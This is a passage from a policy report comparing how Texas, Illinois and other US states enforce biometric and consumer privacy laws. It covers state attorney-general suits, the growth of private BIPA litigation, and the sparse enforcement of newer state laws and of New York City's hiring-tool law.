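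The office has been slower to finish cases than to start them. When Google settled in May 2025, Texas still had suits pending against Allstate, TikTok and General Motors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025). The speed of the Allstate filing shows that the office was willing to use the new statute, but not that the statute works in court.

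### Which laws did the Texas suits use?

The table sorts seven prominent technology suits that Paxton filed between January 2022 and January 2025.

| Filed | Defendant | Subject | Main law pleaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Google | Location and browsing data | DTPA only |
| January 2022 | Google | Smartphone advertising | DTPA only |
| February 2022 | Meta | Face recognition | CUBI, with the DTPA |
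| October 2022 | Google | Faces and voices | CUBI |
| August 2024 | General Motors | Driving data | DTPA only |
| October 2024 | TikTok | Children's data | SCOPE Act, a child online safety law |
| January 2025 | Allstate and Arity | Driving data | TDPSA |

Four of the seven suits (57%) used a statute written for technology, and the other three used only the DTPA. These are well-known cases and not a complete list, and two more DTPA-only suits would turn the majority into a minority.

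Texas sued General Motors under the DTPA and Allstate under the newer TDPSA, though both suits concerned driving data. Timing is one likely reason, since the state began investigating carmakers under the DTPA before the TDPSA took effect, and much of the conduct happened even earlier.

The balance after January 2025 is less clear. *Privacy Legislation in Texas* (Huffman, Treas and Fleischaker, 2026) reports that in 2025 the office brought suits and opened investigations under the TDPSA and the SCOPE Act, among other laws, and that it has added data broker violations to TDPSA cases. But *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) describes Paxton as increasingly turning to the DTPA. The table also leaves out Meta's agreement in August 2026 to pay Texas more than $1 billion over child safety (The Texas Tribune, 2026). For the whole period through 2026,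 the share of suits using a technology statute could well be below half.

### Explaining the silence

Technology may explain part of the delay. In 2001, companies were only beginning to build biometrics into consumer products, and an attorney general might have struggled to find a violation that affected many people. But the equipment was already affordable. The University of Houston Law Center's *Protecting Biometrics Identifiers*, written when the law was new, reported that a fingerprint system cost under $300 per workstation, down from $2,000 a few years earlier. Supporters of the 2001 bill had also warned that a company could easily record a face or voice without the person's knowledge. From 2011, Facebook was doing this to Texans on a huge scale, so technology explains at most the first ten years.

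The law's ban on capture and its maximum penalty were the same in 2022 as in 2001, so a stronger law does not explain the suits. A change of attorney general does not explain them either, since Paxton had held the office since January 2015 and had not used the law for seven years.

The Illinois settlements better explain the timing. Paxton sued Meta a year after a court approved its $650 million Illinois settlement, and sued Google six months after it agreed to pay $100 million in Illinois over Google Photos. Both settlements covered similar claims about the same products. The Illinois cases gave Texas a legal theory to adapt and a rough idea of what the claims were worth. They also reduced the political risk, because an attorney general who follows a $650 million settlement is unlikely to look reckless.

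Texas also had help from private lawyers. Keller Postman and McKool Smith worked on the Meta case, and Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) represented the state against Google. A case with 20 witnesses and hundreds of thousands of pages would be hard for a consumer protection division to handle alone. But Norton Rose Fulbright also handled the location suit, which relied on the DTPA, so outside lawyers help explain how Texas could take on such large companies more than they explain why it chose CUBI.

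Politics may also have affected the timing. Paxton filed the Meta suit on the first day of early voting in a primary where he faced three prominent Republican challengers. He announced it in Marshall, a town that one of them, Louie Gohmert, represented in Congress. Paxton denied any connection, saying that his office had long planned the suit and that Marshall was the natural place to announce it because he had filed it there. He filed the Google biometric suit 19 days before the general election.

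These dates fit the theory that Paxton wanted publicity, but elections alone cannot explain why he sued in 2022. He also ran for reelection in 2018, when Tag Suggestions was still running, and did not use CUBI then. By 2022, the political climate around technology companies had changed. The Texas Tribune described the Meta suit as one of a series of actions against them during a conservative backlash. That same month, Paxton had joined a brief accusing Apple of antitrust violations and opened an investigation of GoFundMe, which had taken down a fundraiser for Canadian truckers protesting pandemic restrictions.

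Two lawsuits are too few to show whether Texas began enforcing its law because of the Illinois example, the outside lawyers or the new hostility to technology companies, since all three were present in 2022. The Illinois example best explains which companies and products Texas chose. A CUBI suit against a company that had never paid over biometric claims in Illinois would weaken that explanation, but Texas does not appear to have filed one.

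The privacy team cannot have caused the CUBI suits, because Paxton announced it more than two years after suing Meta. It very plausibly shortened the wait before Texas sued under the TDPSA. Paxton announced the team five days after the mediation with Meta, so by then the office also had good reason to expect that privacy cases could bring in a great deal of money. Texas sued Allstate within eight months of the announcement, without waiting for private plaintiffs in Illinois to win a similar case first.

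## How does Illinois differ, where individuals can sue?

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, seven years after Texas passed CUBI. Both laws cover the same kinds of identifiers and require a company to get consent before capturing them. But BIPA lets people sue a company that took their identifiers, and according to the Illinois Supreme Court, the law has no other means of enforcement. Texas has filed two suits under CUBI in 25 years, while people in Illinois filed at least 2,300 under BIPA between 2017 and 2025.

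### Notice, consent and fixed damages

BIPA requires a company to tell a person in writing that it is collecting an identifier, why, and for how long, and then to get a written release. Texas also requires notice and consent, but not in writing. An Illinois company generally needs consent again before it discloses an identifier to anyone else, and it must publish a schedule for destroying identifiers.

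Under the Illinois General Assembly's current damages provision, *740 ILCS 14/20*, a person who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. They can also recover attorneys' fees and ask for an injunction.

The fixed amounts make these suits practical because few people could prove how much an unauthorized fingerprint scan harmed them. Hardly anyone would sue over just $1,000, but in a class action, one person can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. An employer that scanned 2,000 workers' fingerprints without a release would owe them at least $2 million if a court awarded the fixed damages in full.

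### From two suits a year to more than 400

The right to sue did not bring quick enforcement. *VIDEO* (Maatman and Riley, 2026), a summary of class action trends for the law firm Duane Morris, puts filings at about two a year from 2008 through 2016. The firm, which defends companies against these suits, counts filings in both state and federal courts. The news site Legal Newsline reports the firm's figures for 2017 and 2019.

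| Year | BIPA suits filed |
|---|---|
| 2008–2016 | About 2 a year |
| 2017 | 57 |
| 2019 | 321 |
| 2022 | 362 |
| 2023 | 417 |
| 2024 | 427 |
| 2025 | 150 |

The firm counted more than 300 suits every year from 2019 through 2024. Its yearly counts since 2017 add up to at least 2,300, even without a figure for 2018.

*The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) explains its counting method more fully but covers only federal courts. Reviewers recorded the type of identifier, the industry and the type of plaintiff in 909 cases from the court database Lex Machina, filed between January 2015 and September 2024. Filings rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020. Biometric Update's *BIPA filings in federal court down* (2024) reports that Bloomberg Law counted only about 90 federal filings in 2020. The two counts may differ in how they treat suits that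 defendants moved from state court. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but both counts indicate that suits became far more common after 2018.

A dispute over a theme park pass caused much of the increase. In 2014 a 14-year-old boy on a school trip to Six Flags Great America had to scan his thumb to activate his season pass. His mother sued on his behalf, saying the park had given them no written notice and obtained no release. Six Flags replied that the boy had suffered no harm. An appeals court agreed that a "technical violation" was not enough to sue.

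The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019). The court reasoned that BIPA gives people control over their biometric data, so a company that takes the data without asking has already caused the harm the legislature wanted to prevent. It added that compliance "should not be difficult" and that its cost would likely be small compared with the damage from misuse.

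Filings were already rising in 2017, before *Rosenbach*. But the ruling removed the best defense for most employers, whose workers could rarely show that they had lost money or had their identities stolen.

In February 2023, the same court gave people five years to sue, in *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*. Two weeks later it ruled on a case brought by Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, who had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use a computer. White Castle did not ask for her consent until 2018, a decade after BIPA took effect. The company argued that it could violate the law only once per person, at the first scan.

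In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three and held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that damages for its 9,500 current and former workers could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per worker. At the lower rate, that is roughly 1,800 violations each. The dissenting judges thought the company gained nothing from later scans because it already had the fingerprint. The majority replied that the text was clear, that judges could award less than the maximum, and that the legislature should reconsider the policy.

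In the two months after *Cothron*, BIPA suits in Illinois circuit courts rose from 74 to 122, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Cases Jump 65% After Seminal Ruling* (2023). Total filings in the Cook County court that handles most of these cases rose only 2.8%, so a general increase in litigation does not explain the jump. *Tims* may explain part of it. The jump faded, since there were only 15% more BIPA suits in 2023 than in 2022.

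### The 2024 amendment

The legislature did reconsider, and since August 2, 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits one violation, for which the person can recover once. The same rule applies to repeated disclosures to one recipient. For White Castle's 9,500 workers, damages for collection would now be between $9.5 million and $47.5 million, with perhaps as much again for disclosure to the vendor that checked the scans.

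The amendment would not have changed the $228 million verdict against the railway company BNSF, because the jury counted one violation for each truck driver who had to scan a fingerprint to enter the company's yards, rather than one for each visit.

Federal judges disagreed about whether the damages limit applied to suits filed before August 2024. One judge ruled in November 2024 that it did, then reversed herself four months later. In April 2026, a federal appeals court held in a case against Union Pacific that the limit covers suits that were pending when it took effect (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit holds BIPA damages amendment applies retroactively* cautions that Illinois's own appeals courts had not yet addressed the question. Experts still expect the ruling to lower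 settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

New suits fell by 65% in 2025, to 150, which is still about three a week. Maatman and Riley attribute the drop to the amendment, which they say led plaintiffs' lawyers to turn to laws with higher damages, such as a California wiretapping statute that allows $5,000 per violation. John Ochoa, another defense lawyer, told Legal Newsline that plaintiffs' lawyers "are running out of people to sue". If he is right, filings would have fallen eventually without the amendment. The timing favors the amendment as the explanation, because filings peaked in 2024 and fell the next year.

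The targets also seem to be changing. Gerald Maatman of Duane Morris told Legal Newsline that lawyers now prefer classes of more than 1,000 people. Recent defendants include Target, Home Depot and the Chicago Cubs, whom fans accuse of scanning faces at Wrigley Field. The Cubs deny using the technology. Walmart faces a proposed class action for allegedly collecting voiceprints from customers' phone calls, according to Kimery (2026), *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls*. In October 2026, users brought a similar case over photos of faces uploaded to the chatbot Grok for editing, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*.

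### Many employers in Illinois, two giants in Texas

Illinois differs even more in who is sued than in the number of suits. Workers brought 58% of the federal cases that Fensom and colleagues studied, and 83% of the workers' cases involved fingerprints, typically scanned by a time clock. Consumers brought the other 42%, mostly over face geometry.

Manufacturers were the largest group of defendants, with 240 cases. About 100 of these were against makers of computers and related equipment, mostly companies that supply biometric technology. The other manufacturers' products ranged from baked goods to aerospace parts. Small employers probably make up a larger share of defendants in state courts, because defendants can usually move a class action to federal court only if more than $5 million is at stake. Legal Newsline describes the typical defendants as Illinois employers "of all sizes and types".

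Texas has sued only Meta and Google under CUBI. A Texas bakery with a fingerprint time clock has little reason to expect a suit, and no enforcement case has tested whether timekeeping counts as a "commercial purpose" under the law.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | People whose rights a company violated | Attorney general |
| Amount per violation | $1,000 or $5,000, or actual losses if higher | Up to $25,000 |
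| In force since | October 2008 | September 2001 |
| Suits | At least 2,300 from 2017 through 2025 | 2 |
| Wait for a suit over Facebook's Tag Suggestions, introduced in 2011 | About 4 years | 10 to 11 years |
| Usual defendants | Employers, retailers, technology companies | Meta and Google |
| Money recovered | At least $1.3 billion | $2.775 billion, including other privacy claims against Google |

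Most of the Illinois money came from a few cases. Facebook paid $650 million, Google $100 million, TikTok $92 million and BNSF $75 million. The dating apps Bumble and Badoo paid $40 million, and Kronos, which makes time clocks, paid $15.3 million.

The Illinois total in the table is an estimate. It adds Facebook's settlement to Duane Morris's totals for 2022 through 2025 and leaves out other settlements before 2022. Legal Newsline first reported the firm's 2024 total as $139.1 million, but Legal Newsline (2026) put it at more than $206 million. The higher figure would bring the Illinois total to almost $1.4 billion.

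Texas therefore recovered about twice as much from two defendants as Illinois residents did from hundreds or more. But Texas has more than twice as many people. Meta's settlement with the Texas attorney general was worth about as much per resident as its private settlement in Illinois, at about $48 and $51 respectively, using the 2020 census. The Texas settlement came later, and the money went to the state instead of to users and their lawyers.

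Differences other than who can sue may explain part of this contrast. Illinois requires a written release, which makes a violation easier to prove. Chicago has many experienced class action lawyers. The states also differ in their politics and in how willing their judges are to read consumer statutes broadly. If the Illinois Supreme Court had ruled for Six Flags in 2019, BIPA might have stayed a minor law even though it lets individuals sue.

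The number of lawsuits also doesn't measure how many companies comply. A national company that adopted consent forms because of BIPA may use them in Texas too, so some Texans may benefit from an Illinois law they can't sue under.

### Did Texas build on the Illinois case against Facebook?

Illinois users sued Facebook over Tag Suggestions in 2015, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Agrees to Pay $1.4 Billion to Settle Texas Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. Facebook stopped suggesting tags by default in 2019 and agreed to settle in 2020. A judge approved the settlement in 2021, and Texas sued over the same feature in 2022.

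The private case had reduced some of the legal risk before Texas filed. In 2018 the federal judge ruled that a jury should decide whether Facebook's machine-learning software made a "scan of face geometry" under BIPA. Facebook had hoped to end the case on that point. CUBI also covers records of face geometry, so Texas's lawyers could see from the ruling that the argument was strong enough for trial. The Illinois Supreme Court also relied on an earlier ruling from the Facebook case when it decided *Rosenbach*. Texas very probably benefited from these public decisions, although Texas courts did not have to follow them.

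There is much less reason to think Texas used the private plaintiffs' evidence. Courts often restrict how lawyers can share documents a company hands over in a lawsuit, and Facebook settled before a trial could make more of them public. Texas also gathered extensive evidence of its own, including testimony from 20 witnesses. It may have known from the Illinois case what to ask for, but no public record shows this.

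Later private litigation could have hurt Texas's case against Meta. In June 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against a man who had never used Facebook but whose friends had uploaded photos of him. Riley explains in *Trend #3* that the court found BIPA did not cover the "face signature" the software made from those photos because it could not identify him. Texas had also made claims on behalf of non-users, but it and Meta had agreed in principle to settle before the ruling.

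If the private suits in Illinois did encourage Texas to act, the Texas record makes enforcement by an attorney general alone look more effective than it would have been without those suits. When no state lets individuals sue over a new kind of conduct, attorneys general will have no private suits to follow.

### The argument over private suits

Supporters of private suits point to the long period in which Texas did not use its law. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the Meta settlement but argued that state regulators "do not always have the resources or the will" to enforce privacy laws, and that companies will not make compliance a priority without strong enforcement. The record supports EFF's claim about regulators. Illinois residents sued over Tag Suggestions while the feature was still growing, but Texas did not sue until after Facebook had announced that it would shut the feature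 down.

Business groups object that the suits punish paperwork errors, because a worker who puts a finger on a time clock every morning knows the clock is reading it, even if the employer never supplied a form. Thirteen organizations, including groups for restaurants, truckers and hospitals, supported White Castle before the Illinois Supreme Court. Maatman and Riley describe privacy suits in general as "cookie-cutter complaints" that threaten crushing damages to force a settlement.

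The objection has some merit for time clocks, but less for face recognition, which can work without a person's knowledge. Even a worker who knowingly scans a fingerprint may not know that the employer sends it to a vendor or keeps it after the job ends, and BIPA's notice is meant to cover both points. Fensom and colleagues add that workers often have less freedom than consumers to refuse a scan.

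Critics also say that lawyers benefit most from these lawsuits. Lawyers usually take about a third of a settlement, according to Legal Newsline. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, put their average fee from BIPA class actions at $11.5 million. That figure can't describe a typical case, because at one third it implies an average settlement of about $35 million, and all the settlements that Duane Morris counted in 2022 add up to only seven of that size. Still, a third of a large settlement gives lawyers a reason to choose cases by the size of the class instead of the seriousness of the harm.

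The 2024 amendment largely fixed the problem behind the critics' best example, the $17 billion estimate for White Castle. It also weakened enforcement against small companies. If an employer negligently fails to get releases from 50 workers before collecting their fingerprints, the fixed damages now total $50,000, and a lawyer taking a third would get about $17,000. A court can award separate fees to workers who win, but few lawyers will want the case. If none takes it, Illinois's attorney general cannot bring it under BIPA.

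## How have other states' laws fared where individuals cannot sue?

The best-known cases come from California and Texas, the two most populous states. Eighteen other states have comprehensive privacy laws in force, counting Florida's narrow one. Suits or settlements are publicly known under only four of these laws. By May 2026, one of the four cases had ended, with a penalty of $85,000.

### Eighteen laws and four first cases

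The table shows when each attorney general could first enforce the law, and the first suit or settlement that included a claim under it. Most of the "none found" entries rest on Osano's *State of US Privacy Enforcement* (2026), a survey by a company that sells privacy compliance software. The survey stops in May 2026, so the table could be missing a case from later in the year. The entries for Virginia, Colorado and Oregon run to early December.

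| State | Enforcement could begin | First public action under the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | January 1, 2023 | None found by December 2026 |
| Colorado | July 1, 2023 | None found by December 2026 |
| Connecticut | July 1, 2023 | July 2025: settlement with TicketNetwork |
| Utah | December 31, 2023 | June 2025: suit against Snap |
| Florida | July 1, 2024 | October 2025: suit against Roku |
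| Oregon | July 1, 2024 | None found by December 2026 |
| Montana | October 1, 2024 | None found by May 2026 |
| Delaware, Iowa, Nebraska, New Hampshire | January 1, 2025 | None found by May 2026 |
| New Jersey | January 15, 2025 | None found by May 2026 |
| Tennessee | July 1, 2025 | None found by May 2026 |
| Minnesota | July 31, 2025 | None found by May 2026 |
| Kentucky | January 1, 2026 | January 2026: suit against Character.AI |
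| Indiana, Rhode Island | January 1, 2026 | None found by May 2026 |
| Maryland | April 1, 2026 | None found by May 2026 |

Enforcement picked up in 2025. *U.S. Privacy Enforcement in 2025* (Francis, Hales and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts three public actions under comprehensive privacy laws before 2025 and fifteen during that year. But in five of the fifteen, Texas sued television makers without pleading a claim under its privacy law. It warned in a footnote to each complaint that it would bring such a claim if the company did not cure its violations. Of the other ten, California brought six, Texas one, and the rest of the country three.

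The table's blanks for Colorado and Oregon are less certain than the others because both states joined an $18 million multistate settlement with 23andMe's bankruptcy estate in 2026. In the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser announces multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe*, Weiser cited the state's "data privacy and security laws", which require consent before a company sells genetic data. If the settlement formally rests on the Colorado Privacy Act, it is Colorado's first case under the act, though it concerns a data breach and brings the state only $394,324. Oregon receives $576,707, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe*.

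The lawsuits against AI companies in late 2026 could also supply some of the missing evidence. Eight states sued OpenAI in October under laws against unfair and deceptive practices (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Oregon sued the company for $2.035 billion in November, accusing it of lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Six days later, Oregon took action over the chatbot Grok on a similar theory (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable*). These actions allege deception, which the older laws cover, but a complaint can also include a privacy claim.

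### Connecticut's single penalty

Four months after Connecticut's law became enforceable, the office of Attorney General William Tong sent a cure notice to TicketNetwork, an online ticket marketplace. The office considered the company's privacy notice "largely unreadable". The privacy notice also left out some of consumers' rights under the law, and the tools for using those rights did not work. TicketNetwork had until January 8, 2024 to fix the problems, according to *State Privacy Enforcement Roundup* (Witt and Cunningham, 2025). The company told the office more than once that it had fixed them when it had not.

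Tong announced the settlement in July 2025. TicketNetwork has to pay $85,000, keep figures on how it handles consumers' requests, and report them to the state. Engrav and Haberman put the payment at $1.5 million, but this looks like a mistake, since the law firm McGuireWoods and three other accounts give $85,000.

The cure period took up only two of the twenty months between the notice and the settlement, so Tong could have sued in January 2024. The company's false assurances probably account for some of the remaining delay, and the rest may just be how long a small case takes in a busy office.

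The Connecticut attorney general's office had sent more than two dozen cure notices in four sweeps of companies' privacy notices. According to the office, only TicketNetwork kept claiming to have fixed problems it hadn't fixed. Osano concludes that the company was penalized for how it treated the office, since its violations were much like those of the other recipients. If that is right, a company in Connecticut could safely have ignored the law until it received a cure notice, as long as it then complied. That has been riskier since the mandatory cure period ended in January 2025, but Osano found no second penalty under the law by May 2026.

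Tong's annual reports help explain the low number. According to Osano, the 2025 report counted 70 complaints under the privacy law and more than 1,830 notices of data breaches. Companies have to report breaches to the state, but nobody has to report an opt-out button that doesn't work, so the office learns of it only if a resident notices and complains or its own staff look for it. The staff do look for violations, and Francis and colleagues list facial recognition, palm recognition, connected cars, genetic data and teenagers' data among the subjects of the office's second annual report.

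Connecticut was also slow to start enforcing an older law, on student data privacy. The legislature passed it in 2016, and the first action under it came in November 2025, when Tong settled with the education company Illuminate over its data breach.

### Utah v. Snap and Florida v. Roku

Utah sued Snap, the owner of Snapchat, eighteen months after its privacy law took effect. The suit is mostly about design features that the state says addict children and make it easier to sell them drugs or exploit them sexually. Utah added three claims under the privacy law:

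- Snap shared personal data and details of conversations with third parties, contrary to its own privacy policy.
- It collected location and biometric data through its My AI chatbot without clear notice or a way to opt out.
- It processed the data of users it knew to be children without verifiable parental consent.

Utah could have brought the first claim as ordinary deception, because it depends on a broken promise. The third overlaps with COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, which already required parental consent for children under 13. Only the second depends mainly on duties that the new statute created.

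Florida's law is so narrow that privacy lawyers disagree about whether to call it comprehensive. Most of it applies only to companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that also earn half their revenue from online advertising, run a voice-controlled smart speaker service, or operate a very large app store. The attorney general argues that Roku, which makes a television streaming platform, meets both the advertising and the speaker test. The complaint alleges that Roku sold children's data and precise locations without consent, and that it avoided finding out which users were children so that it could claim not to know. Florida seeks up to $150,000 per violation involving a child.

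Michigan, which has no comprehensive privacy law, had sued Roku over much the same conduct almost six months earlier. Its attorney general used COPPA, which states can enforce, along with federal and state laws on video viewing records and the state's general consumer protection law. A case of this kind evidently did not require a new statute.

The Snap and Roku suits were still in litigation in May 2026, so it was not yet clear whether the new claims would succeed. The best-known ruling in such a case went against Texas. Osano reports that in April 2025 a judge dismissed the state's suit against Allstate, the first under its privacy law, because the court lacked jurisdiction over the company. Engrav and Haberman still described the case as ongoing that November, so the dismissal may not have ended it.

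### States that send letters

Oregon has no public case in the table, but its Department of Justice has acted on complaints by sending cure letters. The department's *Enforcement Report* (2025) covers the first year of the state's law, when the office received 214 complaints. Of these, 130 concerned the privacy law, and 39 of the 130 involved organizations or data that the law exempts. From the remaining 91, the office opened and closed 38 matters in which it sent a cure letter. Some of the others were duplicates, some concerned companies that were too small or already complying, and some were still open.

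By the end of 2025 the office had received more than 300 complaints and closed more than 70 matters, according to *Oregon Consumer Privacy Act (OCPA)* (Hilton, 2026), a presentation to state legislators by a lawyer in the office. Hilton said companies were "generally receptive" and quick to respond. The privacy unit has five positions, including a technologist, and filled the last one only in August 2025.

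As in California, some companies may have fixed their privacy notices without changing what they do with data, because the office concentrated on "facial violations", meaning problems that staff can see by reading a privacy notice or trying a webform. Oregon's law also entitles people to a list of the specific third parties that received their data. According to the state's own report, many of the companies that drew complaints were still getting this wrong more than a year after the law took effect.

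Oregon's mandatory cure period ended on January 1, 2026, and Hilton told legislators to expect "more robust enforcement". Eleven months later, the office had sued two AI companies but had not announced any case it called its first under the privacy law.

Minnesota's attorney general received more than 200 complaints in the law's first six months, mostly about deleting data, and sent dozens of notices. Most companies that received one quickly corrected the problem, according to Osano. Hudson Cook's *State Watch Consumer Protection Enforcement Update* reports that since January 31, 2026, the office has no longer had to give thirty days' notice before suing.

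Colorado's attorney general also began quickly, announcing the start of enforcement and writing to businesses eleven days after the state's privacy law became enforceable (Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser launches enforcement of Colorado Privacy Act* (2023)). The letters focused on sensitive data and the right to opt out of targeted advertising, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Colorado AG Initiates Enforcement of Colorado Privacy Act*. In September 2025, Colorado joined California and Connecticut in a sweep of businesses that seemed to ignore the Global Privacy Control signal. After more than three years, the office still has no clear public case under the law.

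Virginia's law, in effect since January 1, 2023, is the oldest of the eighteen (Recording Law's *Virginia Data Privacy Laws*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he or she must first send a company written notice naming the provisions at issue and allow thirty days to fix the violation (Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-584. Enforcement; civil penalty; expenses*). This cure period was still in the code in July 2026. The lack of public enforcement in Virginia may therefore be partly due to companies fixing violations after notice, but it is hard to tell because the state publishes much less than Oregon does.

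Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, has at least promised to enforce the law. An amendment effective in January 2026 requires social media platforms to limit minors to an hour a day unless a parent allows more. His office announced in *Attorney General Jay Jones Takes Steps to Keep Virginia’s Children Safe* that it would "fully enforce" the amendment, while a trade association for social media companies was suing to block it.

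Jones then chose the older law for a prominent case. In November 2026 he sued SpaceX, X and xAI over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, seeking up to $2,500 per violation under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). The privacy law allows up to $7,500 (Virginia Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act Summary*). But the state alleges that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, which fits a law against deception much more naturally.

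"No action found" covers different situations. Oregon and Minnesota had brought no public case under their statutes but were getting companies to change. For states such as Iowa and Tennessee, Osano reports neither cases nor letters, so outsiders cannot tell whether their attorneys general are active.

### Busy offices without a privacy law

Some attorneys general in states without a comprehensive privacy law have been more active on privacy than those in states with one. Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026), from a law firm that defends companies in these cases, ranks states by the number of enforcement activities they led from 2020 through April 2026. California is first with 32, followed by New York (26) and North Carolina (24). Neither New York nor North Carolina has a comprehensive privacy law, yet both rank ahead of Texas (19), which does. Connecticut and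 Oregon, which also have such laws, led 11 each, the same number as West Virginia, which has none.

These totals are generous, because Troutman counts published guidance and industry sweeps as well as lawsuits, and includes data breaches and AI. New York and North Carolina may also rank high partly because they are large states. Still, if new privacy statutes were the main reason attorneys general act, states without them should not rank so high.

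Most of this activity costs companies little. Companies paid in only 63 of the 259 investigations and actions in Troutman's data. Excluding twelve settlements of $40 million or more, the median payment was $530,000, about six times what TicketNetwork paid.

In July 2025 Nebraska's attorney general sued General Motors under two older consumer protection statutes, accusing it of secretly collecting and selling driving data, McGuireWoods reports. The suit did not use the state's privacy law, although that law had been enforceable for six months. Timing may explain the choice, as it may in Texas's case against the same company. California alleged that General Motors sold drivers' data between 2020 and 2024. If the Nebraska sales happened in the same years, they came before Nebraska's privacy law took effect.

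### Narrower laws with few or no known cases

Washington passed a biometric privacy law in 2017 that only its attorney general can enforce, and no case under it is widely known. This may be partly because the law does not cover data generated from photographs or video, which rules out suits like the one Texas brought against Meta over Tag Suggestions. That exclusion does not affect fingerprint time clocks, the subject of many suits in Illinois, although Washington's law also exempts some security uses.

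Since January 2020, California has required makers of internet-connected devices to build in reasonable security features. City attorneys, county counsel and district attorneys can enforce this law as well as the attorney general, yet it has no well-known case either, so having several public enforcers evidently does not guarantee a lawsuit. For both laws, though, the lack of a well-known case is weaker evidence of non-enforcement than a blank in the table, because Osano's survey does not cover them and a small settlement could easily have escaped notice.

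Vermont and Texas have seldom enforced their data broker laws. Vermont sued the face recognition company Clearview AI in March 2020, partly under its data broker law. Texas's claims against Allstate's subsidiary Arity included failure to register as a data broker, according to Engrav and Haberman. Beyond these cases, Osano found no significant data broker enforcement in Vermont, Texas or Oregon between January 2025 and May 2026.

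California's privacy agency has brought many cases, so their difficulty cannot be the main reason. The agency set up a special team for this work and takes small cases that a general consumer protection division would probably pass over.

### Health privacy: a quick first case

State attorneys general can also enforce HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, which gives patients no right to sue. Congress let attorneys general sue on their residents' behalf in February 2009, and Connecticut brought the first case eleven months later. It sued the insurer Health Net, which had lost a disk drive holding the records of about 446,000 people in the state and had taken roughly six months to tell them. Health Net settled in July 2010 for $250,000.

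After this quick start, individual states sued occasionally, but the first multistate HIPAA suit came only in December 2018, against a medical software company whose breach had exposed the records of 3.9 million people. Low damages are a likely reason for the slow pace. The 2009 law allows states $100 per violation and no more than $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement, so attorneys general usually add claims under state law.

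Breaches are also unusually easy to discover. The same 2009 law required companies to notify the people affected, so an attorney general often learns of a violation without investigating. Violations of laws on how companies use data internally rarely come to light this way.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's law on automated hiring tools is the closest comparison to the newer AI laws, although a city agency enforces it. Employers that use software to score or screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

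The state comptroller audited the department's work and published the results in December 2025. The department had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

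Independent researchers had already found few signs of compliance. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer that decides the law does not apply publishes nothing, so an outsider cannot distinguish it from one that is ignoring the law.

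The same problem probably explains much of the shortage of complaints. Rejected candidates who never received a notice cannot know that software scored them, so the employers that violate the law most completely are the least likely to draw complaints. An agency will find them only if it checks for itself, as the comptroller's auditors did.

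## Which companies are pursued, and what makes an office act?

Privacy enforcers in California, Texas and Virginia find companies to pursue in similar ways, according to Bloomberg Law's *California, Texas Lead 2026 Privacy Enforcement Efforts* (2026). They search their offices' complaint databases, follow the press, and notice problems as customers themselves. One government lawyer's personal experience led to tests of how well opt-out tools worked. These methods are more likely to catch violations that an ordinary person can notice than hidden ones, such as the undisclosed use of hiring software.

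### Visible faults, famous names and earlier suits

Attorneys general have brought sixteen well-documented actions under comprehensive privacy laws and Texas's biometric law. California brought nine, Texas three, and Connecticut, Utah, Florida and Kentucky one each. The table groups most of these defendants, along with some companies California pursued under other laws over data breaches.

| Target | Examples | What draws the office | Payments to the state |
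|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a fault that staff can see from outside | Sephora, Healthline, Sling TV, Jam City, Disney, Lyft, TicketNetwork | Staff can test a website or app without the company's help | $85,000 to $2.75 million |
| Household-name technology company | Meta, Google, Snap, Roku | Many users, huge potential penalties, publicity | About $1.4 billion each from Meta and Google; the others were still in court in May 2026 |
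| Company that someone else has exposed | General Motors, 23andMe, Illuminate, Blackbaud | A breach, news story or earlier suit reveals the conduct | $3.25 million to $12.75 million in California |

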